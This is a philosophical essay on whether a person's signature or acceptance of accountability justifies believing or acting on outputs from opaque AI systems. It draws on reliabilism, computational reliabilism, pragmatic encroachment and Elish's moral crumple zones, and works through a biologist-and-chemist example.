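# Personal accountability and the justification for relying on opaque AI outputs

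## The question and the terms it needs

When a scientist publishes a result, a doctor records a diagnosis or a lawyer files a brief, they take on a duty to defend it. An AI system now often produces part of the work, and the person who signs cannot follow how the system reached its output. Does the signature make it reasonable to rely on that output? The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and draws on the ethics of responsibility and the philosophy of science.

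The question is also practical, because journals have responded to AI largely by insisting on a responsible human. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Levy (2025) quotes and disputes this position in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship, the last of which is agreement "to be accountable for all aspects of the work" (*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*). In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE 2026).

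### A biologist signs for a claim

Suppose a biologist asks an AI model which enzyme a dangerous bacterium needs to survive. The model names one, but nobody can follow the computation that produced the answer. The biologist finds the answer plausible but does not test it in the laboratory. She publishes the claim under her name, with a note that an AI model produced it.

The biologist is the *signer*. The *recipient* is a chemist in another laboratory who reads the paper and must decide whether to spend a year designing a drug against the enzyme. The *developer* built and trained the model. The model is the source of the claim, but it cannot owe anybody an explanation.

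May the biologist believe the claim? May the chemist believe it because the biologist stands behind it? And may either of them act on it? The question about action needs its own answer, because the chemist could sensibly run a cheap test on a claim that is probably false, or refuse to risk a patient's life on one that is probably true.

Unlike the chemist in this case, most recipients of AI-produced claims probably do not know that an AI produced them. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites an analysis by He and Bu in which roughly 70 percent of journals had policies on AI models, but only about 0.1 percent of the full texts published since 2023 disclosed any use. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43 percent by early 2025.

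### Opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009): a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A program can be opaque to a biologist but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and it may become clear to the biologist once she has studied it. Humphreys also holds that what counts as relevant varies with the kind of process. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

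Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later reworded the definition so that a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and survey every step of the justification. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, prefers this version, arguing that people worry about opacity mainly when they want reasons for a decision and cannot get them.

Learning how a process works removes ordinary opacity. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to X if and only if it is "impossible, given the nature of ..." for X to know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys had human limits in mind, since the computations in most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. In a large research team, by contrast, perhaps no single member understands the whole project, but Koskinen (2023) points out in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*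 that somebody in the community always knows how an ordinary instrument works, and the others can depend on that person.

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. It is *shallow* when a bank will not tell a customer why it refused a loan, although it could find out. It is *standard* when the experts do not know either, and *deep* when even their best efforts could not remove it. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* treats opacity as a matter of degree. It matters a lot to the biologist how opaque her model is, because if the opacity were shallow she could ask the developer.

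Large neural networks, the kind of model in her case, are opaque to their developers as well. Such a network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit the training data. The developer can print out every weight, but the printout explains very little. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks as structurally transparent, but with learned features that lie in high-dimensional spaces and are hard to interpret. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not knowing why a trained network gives a particular output from not knowing how training produced that network. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*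 (2026) takes up Humphreys' later term for deep networks, "representational opacity", which means that no one can tell how the model represents its subject matter.

Koskinen gives an example of this. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch that looks like a jumble of colours to people but made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster. Brown's team had a hypothesis about the cause, but it is still not entirely clear why the patch works.

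Humphreys' argument from speed and complexity supports "impossible in practice" better than "impossible in principle". Researchers in explainable AI do recover parts of what happens inside networks, though Koskinen warns that a simplified model built afterwards may not match how the network reached its result. People are partly opaque too, even to themselves, since no scientist can list every background assumption behind her own work. But the chemist can question a human colleague and hold her to the answers. In the biologist's case the opacity is essential, for her, for the chemist and for the developer.

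### Justification, reliability and trust

*Epistemic justification* is what makes a belief right to hold as far as its truth is concerned. A belief gains no epistemic justification from being convenient to act on or pleasing to a funder.

*Reliability* is the share of a process's results that are true over a stated range of cases. A model could be right nine times in ten about well-studied bacteria and no better than a guess about the biologist's species, so "the model is reliable" has no definite meaning without a stated range. *Validation* means testing how reliable a tool is by comparing its results with an independent standard on cases like those people will use it for.

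To *rely* on something is to count on it to work. *Trust*, in the strong sense that Koskinen finds in most writing on scientific collaboration, is reliance on an agent who can betray the person relying on them and whom others can hold responsible. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. A climber can be betrayed by a partner who carelessly lets go, but only disappointed by a rope that snaps. Some philosophers use a weaker notion that allows trust in machines. In the strong sense, the chemist can trust the biologist but only rely on the model.

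### Answering, paying and taking the blame

Accountability is a relation between people. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) breaks the relation into more parts: a bearer, an object, an expected action, a standard, an audience with a claim to justification, and some consequence if the bearer fails. All of these are easy to identify for the biologist, who has to check her claim about the enzyme and defend it to editors and readers by the standards of her field, or risk a retraction and a damaged reputation. A rule such as "outputs should be verified" specifies the action but not who has to do it.

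If the claim turns out to be false after the chemist has spent the year, what the biologist owes depends on the kind of accountability at issue.

*Answerability* means owing an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defines people as answerable when others can intelligibly ask them for the reasons that justified their conduct, as opposed to its causes. On Kiener's view, a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and failed. The biologist could likewise say why she published and what she had checked without knowing how the model works. It is disputed whether this would amount to answering for the tool itself, which Koskinen doubts anyone can do.

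*Liability* means having to pay for the harm, or to bear a legal penalty. The law sometimes imposes it without fault.

*Blame* requires fault. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe two replies that an answerable person can give to avoid blame. A person who justifies her conduct denies that it was wrong. The biologist, for example, might reply that she was right to publish given the evidence she had. A person who offers an excuse admits that something was wrong but denies that others may fairly blame her, perhaps because the developer gave her false performance figures. If she has neither reply, she is open to blame.

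An insurer could pay for the chemist's lost year without anyone being at fault. A careful biologist still owes the chemist an answer but deserves no blame. A careless biologist whose claim happens to be true has still done something wrong, despite having harmed nobody and owing no compensation. The biologist's signature also does not release the developer from accountability. Baum and colleagues hold that the user of an AI system and its provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

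### Being responsible and taking responsibility

People are responsible for much that they never agreed to answer for, as the driver is. But they can also make themselves responsible. Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, argues that there is room for a normative power to take responsibility, by an act of will, for something one would not otherwise be responsible for, such as the action of one's child.

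*Moral Entanglement* (Goetze 2021) distinguishes three things that "taking responsibility" can mean in everyday use: accepting fault, assuming new obligations, and fulfilling obligations one already has. When the biologist signs, nothing has yet gone wrong, so she has no fault to accept. She is more like Goetze's example of someone who takes responsibility for the department's coffee machine. She assumes obligations, and so lets others hold her to account if she neglects them. *Taking responsibility* for an AI output, then, means openly accepting accountability for something one did not produce by one's own reasoning. This can make her answerable, and perhaps liable by contract, but it cannot make her blameworthy, because blame depends on what she did and not on what she announced.

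Accounts differ on how much a signature has to cover. Levy reads "taking responsibility" for a paper as being able to answer for it and to stand behind its conclusions as the products of reliable methods. Levy argues that many human authors in large collaborations also fail this standard, since often nobody grasps the whole paper. On the more modest reading in Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, authors answer for their own part and must speak up if they suspect irregularities elsewhere. Mirończuk also considers single claims but sets a stricter standard. An author's responsibility for a claim is real only if the author can understand, justify and defend it without treating the model's output as sufficient justification, though the author need not be able to reproduce that output. The biologist as described has a plausible answer but no test, so her signature would be nominal on Mirończuk's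 account, though it would still bind her to answer the chemist's letters.

### Reliable, known to be reliable, answered for

Three facts are easy to confuse. The first is that a process is reliable to some degree, for instance that 80 of every 100 claims of this kind that the model produces are true. This holds whether or not anybody has counted. The second is that someone *knows* the process is this reliable, which requires suitable evidence, such as laboratory tests of a few hundred earlier outputs about similar bacteria. The third is that someone *answers for* a claim, meaning that she has accepted the duty to defend it. She can accept that duty just as well if only 20 of every 100 claims are true.

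If anyone knows that a process is reliable, then it is reliable, but otherwise none of the three guarantees another. For example, an untested model may be reliable, and a thoroughly validated one may produce a claim that nobody takes responsibility for.

The biologist's signature doesn't change how many of the model's 100 claims are true, which is still 80. The model combined with her checks may have a different reliability. Suppose that before publishing she tests the claims, throws out 15 of the 20 false ones, and mistakenly throws out 5 of the 80 true ones. She then publishes 80 claims, of which 75, or nearly 94 percent, are true. That gain comes from the testing and would be the same if she never signed.

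Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, build a similar separation into a formula. For a candidate claim g, let P(g) = 1 if someone presents it as warranted, let V(g) = 1 if humans have completed the verification that such a claim requires, and let R(g) be the set of people who accept responsibility for presenting it. Then responsible presentation requires

P(g) = 1 ⟹ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅.

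Verification and a responsible human are both required, and neither can make up for the lack of the other, no matter how much of the work the AI did. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Stoyanov and Ilieva say explicitly that completed verification does not guarantee truth, so a claim can meet both conditions and still be false.

Not everyone thinks that relying on AI requires both reliability and personal accountability. The philosopher Ortmann thinks established reliability is enough. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) disputes this, holding that those who make scientific judgments must also answer to their community. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, on which good indicators of reliability justify belief in an opaque system's results, likewise gives no role to a person's sign-off in itself.

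Accountability might still bear on the biologist's case in four ways. It might give someone a *reason to act* on the claim, because a person is prepared to accept the consequences of an error. It might serve as an *assurance*, the biologist's word to the chemist that the claim is good. It might be *evidence*, if people with something to lose seldom sign without grounds. Or it might *cause better checking*, so that fewer false claims reach print.

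## Bearing the cost of an error and having evidence for a belief

Suppose the biologist adds a sentence to her paper. If the claim about the enzyme turns out to be false, she will accept the blame and repay whatever the mistake costs anyone who relied on it. There is a short argument that this promise gives nobody a reason to believe the claim:

1. Only what bears on the truth of a claim can justify believing it.
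2. A promise to bear the cost of an error, made after the output exists, does not change how likely the output is to be true.
3. So the promise does not justify believing the output.

Many philosophers who disagree about justification could accept the first premise. Kelly (2025), in *Varieties of Evidentialism*, describes a prominent view that a person's evidence determines what she is epistemically justified in believing. Reliabilists hold that justification depends instead on the reliability of the process that produced the belief, but reliability also bears on truth.

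The second premise depends on timing. By the time the biologist makes her promise, the model has already named the enzyme, and the bacterium either needs it or does not. If the biologist had known beforehand that she would have to pay, she might have checked more carefully, and the chemist may be able to infer something about how sure the biologist is from her willingness to pay. But then the support for the belief would come from the biologist's checks or knowledge rather than from the payment. If an insurer covered every chemist against false published claims without reading any papers, the chemist would get her money back just as she would from the biologist, but she would have no more reason than before to think that the bacterium needs the enzyme.

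### What the promise changes

Say the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. If the chemist acts on it she gains 100 if it is true and loses 1,000 if it is false. Her expected value, which is the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.

She should leave the project alone. It would be worth starting only if the claim were more than about 91 percent likely to be true. Now let the biologist cover the loss:

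0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0 = 90.

The project is now attractive, but the claim is still 90 percent likely to be true. Full cover makes the project worthwhile at any probability above zero. If the claim were only 20 percent likely to be true, the chemist could still expect to gain 20 by acting on it, even though she should think it false.

The loss also remains. The biologist now expects to pay 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so together they are still 10 worse off than if the chemist had done nothing. The arrangement makes sense overall only if the research also benefits somebody else.

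This assumes that the biologist pays. If she offers only to accept the blame and explain herself, the chemist's expected value stays at −10 because the chemist bears the whole loss. A signature on a scientific paper normally carries no promise to pay, so for most readers it does not even change the expected value of relying on the paper.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

Philosophers distinguish reasons of the right kind for a belief, which bear on whether it is true, from reasons of the wrong kind, which show only that holding it would be useful. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, imagine someone who will suffer great pain if he goes on believing that George W. Bush is president. They think he ought to try to lose the belief but is still justified in holding it. They draw on Robert Nozick's distinction between whether a claim is the rational thing to believe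 and whether believing it is the rational thing to do.

The biologist's promise differs a little from the threat, because she will pay if the chemist acts on the claim and it is false, rather than paying the chemist to believe it. The promise is a good reason to act, and becomes a reason of the wrong kind only when the chemist uses it to support the belief. If a colleague asks the chemist why she thinks the bacterium needs the enzyme, it doesn't answer the question to say that she gets her money back if it doesn't.

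The difference matters more once the claim spreads. Suppose the chemist, whose losses are covered if the claim is wrong, writes in her own papers that the enzyme is essential. A third laboratory reads this and starts its own project, though nobody has promised to cover its losses. The chemist had a good reason to take the risk but no reason to believe the claim she passed on.

### Justified belief and justified use

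Accountability may be necessary for using an output even if it does nothing to justify believing it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue for roughly this division in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They assume that machine learning can be a source of knowledge and conclude that people who accept its outputs are implicitly reliabilists. On that view, a reliable model can justify a belief even if nobody can explain how it works. But Smart and colleagues deny that reliability is enough when the output decides what happens to a person.

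Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that scores prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend (strictly, to be re-arrested). Officials use the score to help decide whom to release. A prisoner cannot argue with the model or tell it about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues hold that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge and to being overturned by new information, and that some human must be accountable for it. Because a black box meets none of these conditions, they want institutions to build human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper", around its outputs.

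Surrounding a bad model with accountable officials would not make it more accurate. If COMPAS were wrong half the time, prisoners would have somebody to complain to, but the scores would be as bad as before. Smart and colleagues do not suggest otherwise, and they separately advise users to keep checking whether a model still fits the population it serves.

The distinction between accountability and evidence is less clear when people can challenge a score, though. A prisoner who successfully contests a score often does so by supplying a fact the model lacked, for example that an arrest on his record was a case of mistaken identity. Because that fact bears on whether the score is right, an appeals process is partly a way of collecting evidence, unlike an official's willingness to take the blame.

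### When more is at stake

Some philosophers reject the premise that only what bears on truth can justify a belief. Fantl and McGrath describe two travellers at a station in Boston. One is going on a relaxing holiday and hardly cares whether the train is an express. A stranger tells him that it makes all the little stops, including Foxboro, and he believes it. The other, whose career depends on reaching Foxboro in time, overhears the same remark and decides to check. The two have the same evidence, but Fantl and McGrath think that only the holidaymaker is justified in believing that the train stops at Foxboro. They count a belief as justified when the evidence for it is good enough for knowledge. Jason Stanley made a similar case with a woman who must decide whether her bank will be open on Saturday. He argued that she knows it will be open if little depends on it, but not if a great deal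 does.

An opponent could explain these intuitions away, so Fantl and McGrath also give an argument. The worried traveller knows that if the train stops at Foxboro, boarding without asking is the best thing she can do. If she also knew that the train stops there, she would know that boarding without asking is best, and it would be rational to do so. But it would be irrational, so she does not know that the train stops there. Fantl and McGrath extend this to justified belief, because someone with the same evidence and preferences as a knower must have the same rational choices. They conclude that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true.

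On this principle, the biologist's money seems to matter to the chemist's belief after all. Without cover, the chemist should start the project if the claim is true, but should not start it when the claim is only 90 percent likely, so she is not justified in believing it. With cover, she should start the project even at 90 percent, so the principle no longer rules out her belief.

Fantl and McGrath (2019) accept consequences of this sort in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, a reply to two critics. They concede that a traveller who does not know where the train stops may come to know it when somebody cancels her interview, although she has learned nothing about the train. They admit that this is counterintuitive, but they accept it because they know of no adequate defence of the main alternative, on which knowledge requires certainty.

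This is probably the best case for saying that a promise to pay can help to justify a belief, but I think it is a weak one. The principle states a necessary but not sufficient condition. A chemist with full cover would also be rational to start the project if the claim were only 20 percent likely to be true, but nobody would call her justified in believing it. Cover can at most reduce how much evidence she needs, and it does not provide any.

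Having someone else cover the cost of an error may not even reduce the evidence needed for knowledge. Fantl and McGrath now prefer to say that you know something only if it is warranted enough to be among your reasons for action. Their critics, Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne, had imagined an attendant who charges $500 to say where the train stops, which can make it rational to board without asking. Fantl and McGrath find it odd to suppose that the fee gives the passenger the reason "it goes to Foxboro". It would sound just as odd for the chemist to reason that the bacterium must need the enzyme because the biologist will pay for an error. But cover, like the cancelled interview, reduces what a person would lose by being wrong, so their view may well imply that a covered chemist with fairly good evidence knows something that an uncovered one does not.

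But the biologist takes on the loss that the chemist avoids. Suppose she gains credit worth 100 if her claim is true and suffers embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 50 if it is false. Publishing without a test is then worthwhile whenever the claim is more than one-third likely to be true, and at 90 percent her expected gain is 85. Once she has promised to cover the chemist's loss of 1,000, a false claim loses her 1,050. Her expected value at 90 percent falls to −15, and publishing is worthwhile only if the claim is more than about 91 percent likely to be true.

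If stakes affect justification in the way Fantl and McGrath think, the biologist may have been justified in believing the claim before her promise but not afterwards, on the same evidence, because accepting liability for an error raised the amount of evidence she needed. Fantl and McGrath deny that knowing always gets harder as stakes rise. They claim only that a difference in stakes sometimes determines whether someone knows. If the biologist already had decisive laboratory tests, the added liability would not affect her justification.

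Philosophers who deny that stakes affect justification can give the biologist much the same advice. Keith Lehrer, whom Fantl and McGrath quote, thinks that when a great deal depends on a claim, one should be cautious about giving one's word for it, even if one knows it to be true. On his view, the biologist may be justified in her belief even if it is too early for her to sign. On both accounts, greater liability is a reason to test the enzyme before she signs.

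The premise may need amending, because stakes may help determine how much evidence is enough. But the argument against the promise still holds, because a belief without enough evidence is unjustified no matter who has agreed to accept the consequences of an error.

### Responsibility by an act of will

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch proposes that I can become responsible for some things by taking responsibility for them. I am responsible for my own actions whether or not I accept it, and I cannot make myself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves because it is too far from my agency. The actions of my country or my young children, and the consequences of my actions that I don't control, fall between these cases, in what Enoch calls *penumbral* agency. I am not responsible for these until I take responsibility, but I may have a moral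 duty to take it.

The biologist is responsible for her decision to publish without a test, whether or not she takes responsibility for it. The model's error is an uncontrolled consequence of her decision to use the model, so it plausibly falls within the penumbra of her agency, and she can take responsibility for it. A stranger who had never used the model could not. Kiener doubts that there is usually a responsibility gap for such an act to fill, and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. If he is right, by signing, the biologist mostly acknowledges responsibility she already has.

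People can create obligations by declaring them, as they do when they make a promise, but they cannot make a bacterium need an enzyme by declaring that it does. Enoch's power therefore covers only what people owe one another.

That can be worth a lot to the chemist. If the project fails, a particular person owes her an explanation, and perhaps money, whereas otherwise a biologist and a developer might have blamed each other. Cover can also make useful gambles possible. A foundation might sensibly pay for a year's work on a claim that is probably false if a new drug would be valuable enough.

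A promise of compensation works for losses that money can repair. If a doctor relies on an AI output and gives a patient a fatal dose, the hospital can compensate the family, but the promise does not reduce the patient's own loss. A patient deciding whether to accept the dose should ask how likely the output is to be right, and knowing that somebody will pay if it is wrong is little help.

### Blamed for what they could not control

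Responsibility can also fall on people who had only limited control over the system that failed. Elish (2019) studied accidents in which this happened in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps. They had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that a filter kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error.

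The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had enough information to react, but Elish argues that the automation had left them badly placed to act on it. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

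In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish argues that these people received blame out of proportion to their control, not that they did nothing wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been watching a television programme. The evidence is mostly press coverage, and official investigators did find faults in the design of the systems. Still, the cases show that one can infer little about a system from the fact that somebody is accountable for it. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whether or not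 its sensors were faulty.

The operators in these accidents did not volunteer as the biologist does, but a rule requiring someone to sign off can put people in much the same position. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes by themselves once the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. Looking in the mirror first adds a real check, but a driver who just clicks accepts responsibility for the manoeuvre without making a collision any less likely.

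Blaming the operator can also leave people knowing less about the system if it persuades them that nothing else needs fixing. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while displaying an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software and the manufacturer before the press reported the accidents.

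## Reliability without understanding

If the biologist's promise to cover losses gives nobody a reason to believe that the bacterium needs the enzyme, any justification for believing it has to come from something else. According to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to understand the process, so the theory seems to suit opaque tools well.

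### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that how justified a belief is depends on how reliable the process that caused it is. He noted that the processes that produce unjustified beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often lead people into error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead them to the truth. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away, because people misidentify distant animals more often. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

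The theory has two rules:

1. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing.
2. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a process that does start from other beliefs, such as reasoning, provided that those beliefs are justified and the process is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it mostly leads from true beliefs to true beliefs.

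In Goldman's theory, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process that doesn't depend on other beliefs, or from a conditionally reliable process applied to justified beliefs. The second rule requires only conditional reliability because even perfect reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. Goldman admits that this rule lets errors accumulate. If a belief depends on ten steps that are each 90 percent reliable, and the errors are independent, all ten go right only about 35 percent of the time, but the final belief still counts as justified.

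Neither rule requires the believer to know that the process is reliable. Someone may remember that Lincoln was born in 1809 but have forgotten how she learned it. Goldman thinks she is still justified if she had good evidence at the time and her memory is reliable, even though she could not defend the belief now. Similarly, if the biologist's model is in fact right about 95 percent of such enzymes, she might be justified in believing its answer without having seen a single test. She could not give a colleague her reasons, as accountability requires, but justification as Goldman understands it does not require her to.

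However, the theory is harder to apply to AI. Goldman counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, "though with some hesitation". The model is outside it, so the process would have to be the biologist's habit of reading and believing the model's answers, and that habit is only as reliable as the model.

Goldman also suggests that a process should be general enough to work on beliefs about anything. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserts would produce justified beliefs, and Goldman thinks it would not. Believing whatever one particular model outputs looks similar. The relevant process might then be a broader one, such as believing sources that have done well in tests, in which case it would matter after all whether anyone had tested the model.

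Goldman adds a further condition to deal with people who ignore evidence. In his example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are not genuine. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman thinks Jones is not justified, so he requires that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. If the developer had warned the biologist that the model does badly on this family of bacteria, and she ignored the warning, she would not be justified even if the warning were mistaken. But Goldman has in mind processes such as recalling evidence and thinking through what it implies. He does not require people to gather new evidence, so the biologist need not test the enzyme in her laboratory to meet this condition.

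Critics who doubt that reliability is enough for justification usually imagine a clairvoyant who is reliably right. In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) counts this case among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapted reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. It holds that a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable. The simulation takes the place of the process in the believer's head. They were answering a sceptical argument from essential opacity. If scientists had to check every step behind a result before believing it, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations.

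Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by sometimes requiring reasons. A scientist can be justified in believing a result without first justifying the simulation, but if she thinks a particular test establishes that the simulation is reliable, she has to say why. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, may start by placing people at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, so are the results. Somebody therefore has to check that program, and perhaps also the method of checking it. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

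"Grounds for Trust" lists four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares the simulation's results with real-world measurements.

*Robustness analysis* means checking whether models built in different ways give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one representing individual people and their contacts and the other representing regions linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but 5 to 10 percent more of the population caught the disease in the regional model. Durán and Formanek take the agreement on timing as a good reason to believe that part of the result.

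The other two sources are *expert knowledge* and a *history of successes and failures*, in which builders keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not. Durán and Formanek consider expertise rather weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where there is too little data for thorough validation.

Not all of this applies to the biologist's model. She could validate it in the laboratory. Verification makes less sense, because the network isn't supposed to solve equations that someone wrote down for the bacterium. She could test for robustness by asking several models the same question, but models trained on the same papers might all repeat the same mistake.

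*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An algorithm now counts as reliable if it has a propensity to produce true outputs, so a good record alone is not enough. Durán groups the evidence for reliability into three types of *reliability indicators*. *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates and how well the algorithm handles new kinds of data. *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well its builders used existing theories, concepts and expertise. The *social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and the other ways a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm's outputs.

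Durán uses a notorious example to argue for looking beyond accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. The network had a 95.4 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, which Durán treats as an accuracy of about 95 percent. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had apparently found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions.

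For a reliabilist who defines reliability as the share of true results, a network that identifies criminals from photos with 95 percent accuracy seems reliable, whatever its connection to criminology. One objection is that the 95 percent applies only to the photos it was tested on, in which about 40 percent of the people were criminals. Suppose the network is right about 95 percent of criminals and 95 percent of everyone else, and the police use it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are criminals. It will flag 95 criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so about 84 percent of the people it flags will be innocent.

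The network might also have learned something about the photos rather than the faces, like the classifier Durán mentions that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A connection to established science is evidence that a tool will stay accurate in new settings. But if the network stayed accurate in every new setting, it's hard to see how a reliabilist could still call it unreliable. Any remaining objection would have to be about something else, such as fairness.

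### Could a signature be an indicator?

Expert knowledge is the source in the 2018 list most similar to a person's acceptance of responsibility. An expert may choose better data, notice an implausible result or know where a tool tends to fail. But anyone can accept responsibility, including a head of department who has never used the model. If the biologist is an expert, her knowledge makes the claim more likely to be true whether or not she signs.

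The social type is more promising. Durán describes how the AI system BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors objected that the drug could leave some patients open to other viruses, and the team that had used the system largely accepted this but continued its research. Such exchanges need someone to answer the objections. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make accountability an explicit indicator of the social type in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They ask who is responsible for outcomes and whether the institution's incentives encourage critical thinking.

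They treat accountability as a lasting arrangement and list it alongside training, audits and error reporting. A laboratory where someone must investigate every mistake will probably make fewer of them next year. Signing an output after the model has produced it does not make that output more likely to be true. The signature could count as an indicator of reliability only if signed outputs were true more often than unsigned ones, and someone would have to count to find that out.

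### Which figure applies?

Suppose a tool is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test cases. It gets 8,730 of the 9,000 type A cases right (97 percent) and 770 of the 1,000 type B cases (77 percent). A scientist uses it on a type B case and believes the answer. If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 90 percent of the time, is her belief justified?

Her belief came from using the tool, a process that is 95 percent reliable, and also from using the tool on a type B case, a process that is 77 percent reliable. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the *generality problem*. Goldman recognized it in 1979 but had no precise solution. A process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either 100 percent or 0 percent reliable, depending on whether that one belief was true. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming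 a true belief with a model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations", but this leaves open which situations are relevant.

If the scientist can tell that her case is of type B, she should use 77 percent. Relying on the average would mean ignoring evidence, as Jones did. If she cannot tell, and cases reach her in the same mix as in the tests, 95 percent is the right figure for betting on the answer. It is less clear that a reliabilist should use it, because on Goldman's theory justification depends on the process rather than on what the believer knows about it, and the process is in fact bad at cases like hers.

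The tool's overall accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. In a laboratory where half the cases are of type B, it would be right 87 percent of the time, so the 95 percent figure would be of no use there. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

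Narrower categories seem better, but they contain fewer tests. With 770 right out of 1,000, the tool's true accuracy on type B cases is probably between about 74 and 80 percent. If only 20 of those cases involved the scientist's own species, and the tool got 15 of them right, its true accuracy for that species could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent. A sensible policy is to use the narrowest category that the user can recognise and that contains enough tests to give a useful estimate. This doesn't solve the philosophical problem, though, because the answer then depends on which tests people happen to have run.

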